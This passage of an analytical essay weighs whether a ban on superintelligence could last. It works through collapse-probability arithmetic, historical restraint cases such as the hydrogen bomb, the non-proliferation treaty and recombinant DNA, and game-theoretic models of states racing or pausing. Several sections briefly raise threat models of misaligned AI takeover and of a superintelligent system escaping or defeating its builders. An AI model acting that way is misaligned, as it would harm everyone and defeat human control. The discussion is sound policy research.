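Readers criticised Sharpe from both sides. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, objected that people who call a moratorium unrealistic help make it so. Carl Shulman, who opposes a pause by the United States alone, thought Sharpe had left out the strongest reason for opposing it, that it would tighten the race with China. But Shulman also wrote that the American and Chinese governments could stop their own companies from recklessly building AI that could overthrow them, if they believed the risk was serious and wanted to prevent it. His doubt is about politics, specifically whether the two governments will become that convinced and agree with each other.

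### How long a ban might last

Bostrom's conjecture doesn't specify when a technology will be built, so it would be true whether superintelligence was first built in 2030 or in 2900. Bostrom also says that the consequences may depend on the order in which technologies arrive. Someone could accept the conjecture and still want a ban for the next hundred years, to leave time for alignment research. The conjecture implies that a ban is pointless only if one also assumes that the ban would be short or that people would do nothing useful with the time.

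How short it would be depends on how likely it is to collapse in any given year. If that chance is the same every year, call it *p*, then the ban survives *n* years with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A ban with a 2 percent chance of collapsing each year has about a 36 percent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of lasting 50 years. Lowering the annual chance of collapse to 0.5 percent raises that to about 78 percent.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Survives 10 years | Survives 50 years | Survives 100 years |
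|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 0.5% | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 0.2% | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

If a ban on superintelligence has the same nonzero chance of collapsing every year, the probability that it survives keeps falling towards zero, so it eventually fails. The same is true of anything with a constant yearly chance of happening, including nuclear war. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 percent a year, the probability of avoiding one is 0.61 over 50 years and below 0.01 over 500 years. Most people would still want to lower that yearly chance, and it makes just as much sense to lower a ban's chance of collapse. Cutting it from 2 percent to 0.5 percent a year more than doubles the probability that the ban lasts 50 years.

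The yearly chance that the ban fails probably wouldn't stay the same. It could fall as governments got used to an agreement and built institutions around it. For AI it seems more likely to rise, because better algorithms and cheaper chips would make cheating easier. If it starts at 0.5 percent and rises by a tenth of a percentage point every year, the ban has only about a 0.22 probability of lasting 50 years, which is lower than with a steady 2 percent. But governments can sometimes repair an agreement that has broken down, and even a ban that fails after 30 years has held off advanced AI for that long.

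Nobody knows how likely advanced AI is to be built if it can be. The best evidence comes from earlier attempts to hold back dangerous technologies, though these differ widely in what people gave up and how they checked compliance.

### The hydrogen bomb

In October 1949, two months after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the General Advisory Committee of the US Atomic Energy Commission considered whether the United States should rush to build a hydrogen bomb. The committee of scientists, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought an all-out effort had a better than even chance of success within five years, but all eight members who attended advised against it.

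Six of them wrote that the United States should never produce such a weapon, because its power had no limit and it might become a means of genocide. The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to develop one. They thought the pledge would not need inspectors, because American instruments would probably detect any test and the United States already had enough atomic bombs to retaliate if another country broke its word.

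The military temptation to build the hydrogen bomb was about as strong as it could be, because the hostile Soviet Union had just ended the American monopoly on the atomic bomb. President Truman overruled the committee on 31 January 1950. By most accounts, he mainly asked his advisers whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, and when they said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice. The United States tested its first large thermonuclear device in 1952. The Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear bomb in 1953 and a full one in 1955.

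The unanimous advice of the scientists who best understood the weapon failed within about three months, which makes this a strong example for people who believe in inevitability. However, Herbert York, the former Pentagon scientist who wrote with Wiesner about the arms race, later concluded in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could safely have waited. He argued that it could have relied on very large atomic bombs in the meantime and would have had time to catch up after detecting a Soviet test.

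Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that nothing would have dissuaded Stalin from building it, and that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of stupidity. York and Sakharov could both be right, since York was judging whether it was safe to wait and Sakharov was judging whether the Soviet Union would wait too. If they are, American restraint would have delayed the hydrogen bomb by only a few years. But nobody can be sure, because the United States never proposed the pledge.

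### Nuclear non-proliferation

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. *Paths Untaken* (2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas on Verfassungsblog, collects examples of technologies that people delayed or gave up. It puts the number of nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered at roughly 31 to 38, most of which ended without a lasting arsenal. Some of those states had the money and engineers to build one, and a neighbour they feared.

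Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency account for their nuclear material. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while a member of the treaty, and inspectors discovered its extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. The agency then drew up stricter rules, which many states have accepted. South Africa built six bombs, took them apart and let inspectors examine the records. North Korea joined the treaty, violated it, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

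The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the most encouraging of the cases, because many governments gave up weapons they had strong reasons to want. But Japan, South Korea and West Germany gave up less than it seems, because American protection gave them some of the benefit of nuclear weapons. The treaty also let the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them. It has slowed the spread of these weapons to other states, but it has not stopped the states that were already ahead. A halt to AI would have to begin by stopping the leading developers.

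The treaty has lasted for 56 years, but this is only weak evidence that its yearly chance of collapse is much lower than 2 percent. By the same arithmetic as before, a treaty with a 2 percent yearly chance of collapse would last that long about one time in three.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

In 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme to develop germ weapons. Three years later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened for signature a treaty that banned developing, producing and stockpiling them, and it came into force in 1975. The temptation to build these weapons seemed weak, because germs are hard to aim and slow to work, and a superpower with thousands of nuclear warheads had little need of them. This may be why the governments created no inspectorate.

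The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work was hidden in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

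Some Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating as well. Inspectors might have shown them they were wrong. A state that cannot check on its rivals may break an agreement it would otherwise have kept, even when the agreement bans something of doubtful use. Most parties do seem to have kept their promise. That is enough for a treaty on anthrax, since one violator cannot easily destroy everyone else, but it may not be enough for a treaty on superintelligence.

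### Recombinant DNA and human cloning

Biologists have a better record, at least with experiments that few people outside the field were waiting for. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, that someone might put genes from a tumour virus into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Nobody policed the moratorium, but as far as anyone knows, everyone in the field complied. The field was small, its members knew one another, and anyone who violated the moratorium would have had trouble publishing the results.

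The biologists who paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 gave up about eight months of work in the most exciting part of their field. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the experiments, with stricter precautions for the riskier ones. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976. Genentech, one of the first companies to sell products based on this research, started the same year, and American regulators approved its bacterial method of making human insulin in 1982.

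During the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments, scientists stopped, agreed on precautions and then resumed, which is how people who want to pause AI would like a pause to work. But the scientists stopped before companies and investors had much at stake. It is hard to say whether they could have done so in 1982, when insulin made with recombinant DNA was about to reach pharmacies.

Restraint on human reproductive cloning has lasted much longer. Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, the only lamb to come from 277 attempts. Many countries then banned cloning people. The United States has no federal ban, and a United Nations declaration of 2005 is not binding, so the restraint depends on a mix of national laws, medical licensing and disapproval by other scientists. In 2002 a company linked to a religious sect claimed to have produced a cloned baby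 but never offered proof. Nobody has made a credible claim of cloning a person, even though Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys.

Human cloning offers little benefit. Few people want to be cloned, infertile couples have other options, and early attempts would probably result in many miscarriages and sick children. But a similar taboo, against editing the genes of embryos that will be brought to term, has already been broken. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, which most of his field regarded as forbidden. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Disapproval and the threat of punishment had not stopped him, though his experiment put only a few children at risk.

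### Whether the cases are hand-picked

People who argue against inevitability tend to cite the same few examples, so a sceptic may suspect that they left out hundreds of technologies that nobody managed to stop. AI Impacts, the organisation where Grace works, has tried to be more systematic. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to other people. That excludes projects that failed for lack of money or because their backers feared for their own safety. But the researchers still pick cases by hand, finding candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, and then choosing the promising ones.

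AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, last updated in October 2023, has a short list of three cases that the researchers had investigated and eleven that they had not. Some of the eleven look doubtful. Airships, for instance, may have declined simply because aeroplanes are faster.

Maas searches more broadly and finds more cases, including projects that people dropped for reasons unrelated to safety. For example, inventors in England neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. A Soviet committee scrapped an early version of the internet. Edward Teller, the physicist who campaigned for the hydrogen bomb, also planned a weapon 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it. Maas says that the reasons are often hard to separate. Sometimes officials thought a technology would not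 work or would cost too much, and sometimes they were fighting one another. He finds only a few cases in which people seem to have held back because of danger, treaties or public pressure.

Hand-picking the cases matters less if they only need to show that restraint is possible. Sharpe calls his examples "existence proofs", which require only one good example. If people have ever held back for decades from a useful technology that they knew how to develop, then the pressure to develop it isn't irresistible, at least over decades. But such a list can't show how often restraint succeeds, because nobody has counted the failures. It also can't refute Bostrom's conjecture, because someone may still clone a person in 2150.

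Maas points out that there is also a bias in the other direction. The weapons that governments built are better known than the ones they didn't, which are recorded mainly in specialist histories. If a government gives up a promising weapon, people also tend to assume later that it would never have worked. So the true number of cases may be larger than any list suggests. Because one bias inflates the record and the other deflates it, nobody can use these cases to calculate how often efforts not to build advanced AI would succeed.

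### Whether any of them was as tempting as AI

The more serious objection is that almost nobody loses a fortune from a ban on cloning. The three cases AI Impacts investigated are useful here because the researchers chose technologies with a great deal of value at stake. Rick Korzekwa drew lessons from them in 2023, in a text now titled *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*

One of the cases is geoengineering, mainly spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. Korzekwa puts its potential benefit at 1 to 10 trillion dollars a year, and its cost at about a thousandth of that. Climate scientists and campaigners have blocked even small experiments. Another case is nuclear power. Italy banned it, and US safety rules have made plants about ten times as expensive to build. The third is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately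 infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have made covid vaccines available more than a month earlier, but nobody ran one for covid until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual methods.

These are large sums even if the estimates are rough. (For nuclear power, the project's list gives 1 to 10 billion dollars a year, while Korzekwa writes of tens of billions.) But the value to society is not the same as the temptation to any one company or government. Everybody gains if the world warms more slowly, but no company can charge them for it. Pfizer would not have earned much more by finishing its covid vaccine a month earlier. Korzekwa says it's unclear whether the temptation in these cases was closer to 10 billion dollars or to a trillion, and he considers this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance.

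AI companies, by contrast, can charge their customers directly. Korzekwa expects them to capture the value of AI more easily than anyone could with geoengineering or nuclear power, and he cites Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI. Investors have since put in far more. Maas adds that governments found it easier to drop a technology when its development was long and uncertain and produced nothing profitable along the way, or when a single institution controlled it. AI has profitable uses at every stage of development, and many companies are developing it.

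The cases offer some help in judging what could stop people from pursuing such a prize. Korzekwa gives most of the credit to social norms that regulators can enforce. He imagines that a drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of the rules would lose its standing among doctors and might not survive. Regulators also tend to err on the side of refusal, since people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something good. He thinks the world would be much safer if people saw building AI in defiance of regulations as similarly villainous, though he doubts that a taboo can take hold in a field where so many people have already staked their careers.

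Limits on use can also slow a technology down in the long run. Nuclear plants were getting cheaper as companies built more of them, until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition cut the number of new plants. Engineers then had fewer chances to learn, and nuclear power has stayed expensive. This partly answers Bostrom's argument that neglected technologies keep getting easier, because much of that progress comes from building them. It is less reassuring about AI, because a company could learn a lot from experiments inside its own data centres even if a government stopped it from selling the results.

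Taboos in science can also end suddenly. Researchers largely avoided publishing on geoengineering until 2006, more than 30 years after the idea first came up. Then one prominent figure in the field published on it, and within two years the number of papers grew more than twentyfold.

Even regulating AI as successfully as nuclear technology might not be enough. Most risks grow with the amount of a technology that people build. Two nuclear power stations, for example, create about twice the waste problem of one. Korzekwa points out that a single superintelligence might be enough to cause a global catastrophe. If so, a ban that stopped nearly everyone would still fail. None of the historical cases comes close to stopping everyone under comparable pressure to build. Human cloning comes closest to complete restraint, but hardly anyone wants it, whereas many governments wanted nuclear weapons and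 nine have them.

However, under a ban on superintelligence, companies could still sell AI systems below the dangerous level, including ones that help find drugs or write software. They would lose only what superintelligence would have added, though that loss could still be most of the trillions that Amodei expects, since he is counting on systems that outperform Nobel Prize winners. Nobody knows where the dangerous level begins, so governments would be arguing over the limit with companies that earn more the closer their systems get to it.

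## What models of competition say about racing and halting

A limit on AI is much harder to keep if the racing assumption is true and everyone does better by breaking the limit. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, can show when the assumption holds. Its models can't predict what any government will do, but they require anyone who calls racing rational to specify how much the competitors want to win, how bad they think a disaster would be, and how likely they think one is.

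### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

The usual argument for racing treats AI as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer joint restraint to joint defection. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put the argument in this form in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) before arguing against it. Two states each decide whether to race or hold back. In each cell, the first number is State 1's payoff and the second is State 2's.

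| | State 2 holds back | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| State 1 races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If State 2 holds back, State 1 gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If State 2 races, State 1 gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. So State 1 races in either case, State 2 reasons the same way, and each ends up with 2 when both could have had 3. Promising to hold back doesn't help, because each would gain by breaking the promise.

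In a trust game, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, and racing if the other races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that AI is really a game of this kind, with payoffs such as these:

| | State 2 holds back | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 holds back | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| State 1 races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each state now does best by copying the other, so two outcomes are stable: both hold back, or both race. In either case, neither state can gain by changing its choice alone. Both would rather hold back together, but a state that expects the other to race will race too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the exact numbers, but taken at face value, the numbers imply that a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one in three chance that the other will.

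Governments in a prisoner's dilemma need punishments harsh enough to make cheating on an agreement unattractive, while governments in a trust game mainly need to know that the other side is keeping it.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, give a simple test for which game two states are playing. They assume that one of two equally capable countries will certainly develop AGI. The country that develops it receives *A*, the other receives the smaller amount *B*, and if either of them accelerates, both pay an expected cost *c* for the added danger. Each has an even chance of being first if they go at the same pace. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

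(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*,

because the extra chance of coming first is then worth more than the danger. Otherwise they are in a trust game. Suppose, for example, that a country that accelerates alone comes first 80 percent of the time, so that *x* is 0.2. Racing is then the better choice against a restrained rival only if the danger costs less than 30 percent of the difference between first and second place. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND study, also concludes that counting existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

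Abraham and her colleagues assume that if either country accelerates, both bear the whole cost. A country whose rival accelerates therefore can't reduce the cost by holding back, however large it is.

Some models also have countries choose repeatedly between racing and halting. Players in a repeated game often cooperate because they can punish cheating in the next round. AGI weakens this threat, since there may be no next round after somebody has built it. The threat still works while AGI seems distant, if countries can detect cheating and gain more in the meantime from joint restraint than from joint acceleration. An agreement is therefore probably easier to keep if governments make it early.

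### Teams that trade safety for speed

Much of this work builds on an older model in which no team can stop. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

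A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. By cutting safety slightly, a team raises its chance of winning in proportion to 1/*µ*, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also adds danger to the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

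*s* = *µ* / (*en*),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. So teams take more risk when they are more hostile or more numerous, and less when skill matters more than haste.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know only their own capability and when they know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when *µ* is 1, which means the largest possible difference in skill is worth as much as abandoning every precaution.

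| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by cutting corners on safety. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it has to take risks if the runner-up is close behind. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, a larger field makes it more likely that the winner is a strong team that had no need to hurry.

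This seems to count against inspections, which any agreed halt would need. But the harmful knowledge in the model is how close each team is to success, and inspectors only have to find out whether anyone is building at all, though they may not always be able to learn that without also learning how close a team is. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy also makes it harder to build trust.

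In this model, even a team that chooses full safety builds the AI. The model is about how recklessly teams race, so it can't show whether they would be better off stopping.

### A model in which states can pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can choose to pause. The preprint, from May 2026, has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. The mathematics is simple enough to check, so any bias from this affiliation would matter mainly in the choice of assumptions.

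A state that races accepts a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. A state that pauses halts temporarily to make its work as safe as possible, and accepts no chance of catastrophe if it wins. Four other quantities determine what the states do:

| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Capability gap, Δ | How far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard in computing power, research and wealth |
| Winner's advantage, *W* | How much worse it is to lose safely than to win, from 0 (no worse) to 1 (the winner takes everything) |
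| Cost of loss of control, *C* | How bad a catastrophe is for both states, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1 |
| Uncertainty, *σ* | How loosely a lead or a burst of speed translates into victory |

A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely, and −*C* if either of them wins and loses control. Writing *s* for the chance that the winner avoids catastrophe, which is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, a state's expected payoff is

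P(win) × [*s*(own) − (1 − *s*(own))*C*] + P(lose) × [*s*(rival)(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*(rival))*C*].

A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/*σ*), where e is about 2.72. Roussel and colleagues describe *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But in the formulas, one of the states always builds it, so *σ* measures how much luck affects which state does.

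Depending on these quantities, the states end up in one of four "worlds":

| World | What the states do | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | They fear losing more than catastrophe, especially when they are nearly level |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other | They fear catastrophe enough to prefer a joint pause, but not enough to pause alone |
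| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | The frontrunner is likely to win anyway, and the laggard sees a chance to overtake it |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | They fear catastrophe so much that racing has no appeal |

### A worked case

A simplified case, with round numbers that do not come from the preprint, shows where the boundaries between these worlds fall. Two states are equally capable, and the winner takes everything, so *W* is 1 and losing safely is worth 0. If only one state races, it wins 80 percent of the time. As before, a racer's victory brings catastrophe 15 percent of the time. The payoffs to one of the states are:

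| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.5 | 0.2 − 0.12*C* |
| State races | 0.68 − 0.12*C* | 0.425 − 0.15*C* |

If both sides pause, each has a 50 percent chance of a safe win. If only one races, it wins 80 percent of the time and keeps control in 85 percent of those cases, so it has a 68 percent chance of a safe win. The side that pauses has a 20 percent chance of a safe win, and both face a 12 percent chance of catastrophe. If both race, each has a 42.5 percent chance of a safe win, and the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent.

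A state facing a rival that pauses should pause too if 0.5 is more than 0.68 − 0.12*C*, which is true when *C* is above 1.5. A state facing a rival that races should pause only if 0.2 − 0.12*C* is more than 0.425 − 0.15*C*, and that requires *C* to be above 7.5. So:

- Below 1.5, both race. This is a prisoner's dilemma, since each would still be better off if they both paused.
- Between 1.5 and 7.5, they are in a trust game.
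- Above 7.5, both pause, whatever they expect of each other.

A competitor must fear catastrophe much more to justify pausing alone, because doing so lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15 percent to 12 percent and more than halves the chance of a safe win.

States have less reason to race if losing is less bad. With *W* at 0.7, a state whose rival wins safely still gets 0.3, perhaps because it shares in the new medicines. The payoff when both pause rises to 0.65, and a lone racer gets 0.74 − 0.12*C*, so a joint pause is stable when *C* is above 0.75. A state facing a racer gets 0.404 − 0.12*C* by pausing and 0.5525 − 0.15*C* by racing, so the state pauses alone when *C* is above 4.95.

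*W* and *C* affect the choice only through the ratio (1 + *C*)/*W*, which is the gap in value between a safe win and a catastrophe divided by the gap between a safe win and a defeat. In both versions of the case, a joint pause becomes stable when this ratio exceeds 2.5, and pausing alone becomes worthwhile when it exceeds 8.5. A government that thinks losing control of superintelligence would be three times as far below a safe win as losing the race should therefore prefer to pause if it trusts its rival to pause too. A ratio of three doesn't seem extreme, since losing control could lead to extinction.

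The 15 percent figure also matters a lot. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, and they note that median forecasts of extinction alone are often around 5 percent. If racing carries only a 5 percent risk and a lone racer still wins 80 percent of the time, a joint pause is stable only when *C* is above 6.5, and pausing alone makes sense only when *C* is above 27.5. But someone who uses the lower figure probably has a worse outcome in mind, so their *C* should be higher too.

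Greater uncertainty favours pausing because speed adds less to a state's chance of winning. For equal states with *W* at 1, the preprint's formulas give the two boundaries as about 1.6 and 8.9 when *σ* is 0.1. When *σ* is 0.2, a lone racer wins 68 percent of the time instead of 82 percent, and the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

A clear lead changes the game more. Suppose the frontrunner would win 80 percent of the time if both states made the same choice, and the laggard can raise its own chance from 20 percent to 50 percent by racing alone. With *W* at 1, both race if *C* is below 2.4, and both pause if it is above 3. In between, the frontrunner would rather pause even if the laggard races, so the laggard races. There is no longer a trust game at any value of *C*, and the states pause at a much lower *C* than equal states, which need 7.5 to pause without trusting each other. This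 fits Roussel and colleagues' finding that the pressure to race is greatest when states are closely matched.

### Why winning might not be worth it

Well before Roussel and colleagues built their model, Grace argued in *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, a 2023 essay for Time, that someone can at least win a classic arms race, but "with AI, the winner may be advanced AI itself". In an extreme version, which she calls a "suicide race", building the weapon destroys both sides. She compared the AI race to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person reasons that, although sprinting might break the ice, Bob might sprint, and he can sprint more carefully than Bob.

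In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) responds to the common argument that AI companies are plainly racing by saying that they may be making a mistake. If champions play chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, their behaviour doesn't make it a chess tournament. She also imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, though nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. The fact that other cities are doing this doesn't give a city a good reason to do the same.

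She thinks the confusion does harm in two ways. People use the race to justify imposing great risks on others, and they give up on coordination because they assume their rivals' interests commit them to racing. Neither is justified unless racing really is in each side's interest. Her analogy leaves out one reason to hurry, though. If a rival's horse does contain treasure, the rival may use it to conquer everyone else.

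Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from that fear. They assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. They argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous, for three reasons.

The most immediate danger of racing is war. If one state is about to gain the power to disarm all the others, the others have good reason to attack its data centres first. A state can race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals don't understand what is at stake, don't know about the project, or believe they can still win. But the argument for racing assumes that rivals do understand the stakes, and a project of that size would be hard to hide. If rivals can still win, the racing state can't be sure of victory.

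Katzke and Futerman also argue that a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could defeat the state that built it. A decisive advantage probably requires a very sudden leap in ability, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress or step in to stop it. But a sudden leap also leaves the least time to work out how to control the system.

Their third danger applies even if the system obeys. The few people in charge of it would have as much power over their own country as over foreign ones, so a project meant to protect American democracy from China could end it instead. This is a strong reason for citizens to oppose a race, but perhaps a weaker one for the leaders who expect to be in charge. An authoritarian government would also have less reason to worry about this danger.

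In Katzke and Futerman's trust game, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspectors don't need to be perfect, because the worse a race would be for everyone, the more doubt a state can tolerate about whether its rival is holding back.

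Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same kind of game in four steps, changing one payoff at a time:

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race is more dangerous than its supporters admit | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation makes joint restraint more valuable | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

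Those who argue that a race is more dangerous than people think list several possible catastrophes that rest on different assumptions, including takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of obedient AI, and preventive war. A race also leaves less time for safety research. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it.

They doubt that the winner would dominate the others, because a small lead may not be enough. Rivals could sabotage the winner's data centres or steal its model, since AI companies can't yet keep out the best-resourced state hackers. If AI improves fast enough for the leader to pull far ahead, the leader is also more likely to lose control of it.

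Lowering the payoff for a joint race from 2 to 1 leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma. A government can be convinced that a race would be terrible for everyone and still want to race, as long as it prefers winning alone to joint restraint. Even if it values those two outcomes equally, it never does worse by racing. The game becomes a trust game only when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the value of joint restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation reduces the risks and may make war less likely. The higher value is plausible, but their argument relies on it heavily.

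A state that races alone also hurries, so the dangers described should lower its payoff too. Cutting that payoff from 4 to 2 would already have produced a trust game.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), the most recent paper in this line, stresses that governments can't count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so two states could go to war with each expecting to win. Uncertainty about who is ahead makes racing less attractive in models like Roussel and colleagues', where the loser accepts its payoff, but it could be dangerous if the loser can attack.

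### Why leaders might race anyway

Leaders act on their own estimates of the danger. In the worked case, suppose one government puts *C* at 5 and the other at 1. The less worried government races whatever the other does. The more worried one then gets −0.325 by racing and −0.4 by pausing, so it races too. One government with a low estimate is therefore enough to start a race, unless the other is worried enough to pause alone.

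A leader may also accept the danger but value victory more. Someone who thinks foreign domination is as bad as extinction has a *C* of 0 when the winner takes everything, and should race. Leaders may have personal motives too. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post with its own model, observed that getting superintelligence soon could let an individual decision-maker live approximately forever instead of dying of old age.

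Leaders may also doubt that a pause would improve safety much, especially if, as Bostrom expects, alignment research goes fastest once researchers have advanced systems to study. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that this may be true and that such systems could do some of the research themselves. In Roussel and colleagues' model, this doubt cannot arise because a state that pauses makes its own AI completely safe.

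Distrust is probably the most serious obstacle. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays made an influential case for racing, thinks any arms control agreement would be very unstable close to superintelligence. A state that broke it could gain a permanent lead within months, and each state would fear that another was about to. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes both him and another critic, Hunter Ash, who argues that nuclear deterrence is a bad precedent. States can build nuclear weapons without using them, and strike back if attacked. But if creating superintelligence is itself the danger, building it is equivalent to using it, and a state that has held back has nothing to retaliate with.

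Distrust matters even when both states would prefer a joint pause. In the worked case with *C* at 2, a state should pause only if it is at least 73 percent sure that its rival will. The threshold falls to 43 percent with *C* at 3 and 15 percent with *C* at 5. So a government that is only moderately worried about AI needs a lot of reassurance that its rival will pause, but is less likely than a more worried one to put political effort into getting it.

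Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a rational state builds superintelligence despite the danger. The United States is about to build it and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad, whether China loses control or dominates everyone, so it builds. If an agreement with inspections lowered the chance of China building it to 5 percent, the United States would be safer holding back.

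Some supporters of racing think a rival will race no matter what. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do in that case, because they don't believe any rival is certain to race, and a state that races makes its rivals more likely to race. Critics of a moratorium often have in mind a country that stops alone. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that Roussel and colleagues quote, warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Pausing alone is usually a bad choice in the worked case too. With *C* at 3, a lone pauser gets −0.16, compared with −0.025 if it also races. But each state would get 0.5 if both paused.

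All these models also treat a state as one person with one set of interests. Roussel and colleagues concede that a governing party has to think about the next election, when voters may reward a visible lead in technology more than a slightly lower chance of catastrophe. Companies also have their own interests. Grace remarks that whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter much to most people but can matter enormously to the researchers and investors involved.

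### A temporary pause and a permanent ban

In Roussel and colleagues' model, one state still builds superintelligence even if both choose what the paper calls a moratorium. Each has an even chance of being the one to build it, and it is certain to be safe, so the payoff in the worked case is 0.5, half the value of a safe superintelligence. The result therefore assumes that a pause gives researchers enough time to solve alignment, which, according to the uniqueness claim, nobody knows how to do. It supports waiting for a technical solution, but doesn't show that states would agree never to build superintelligence.

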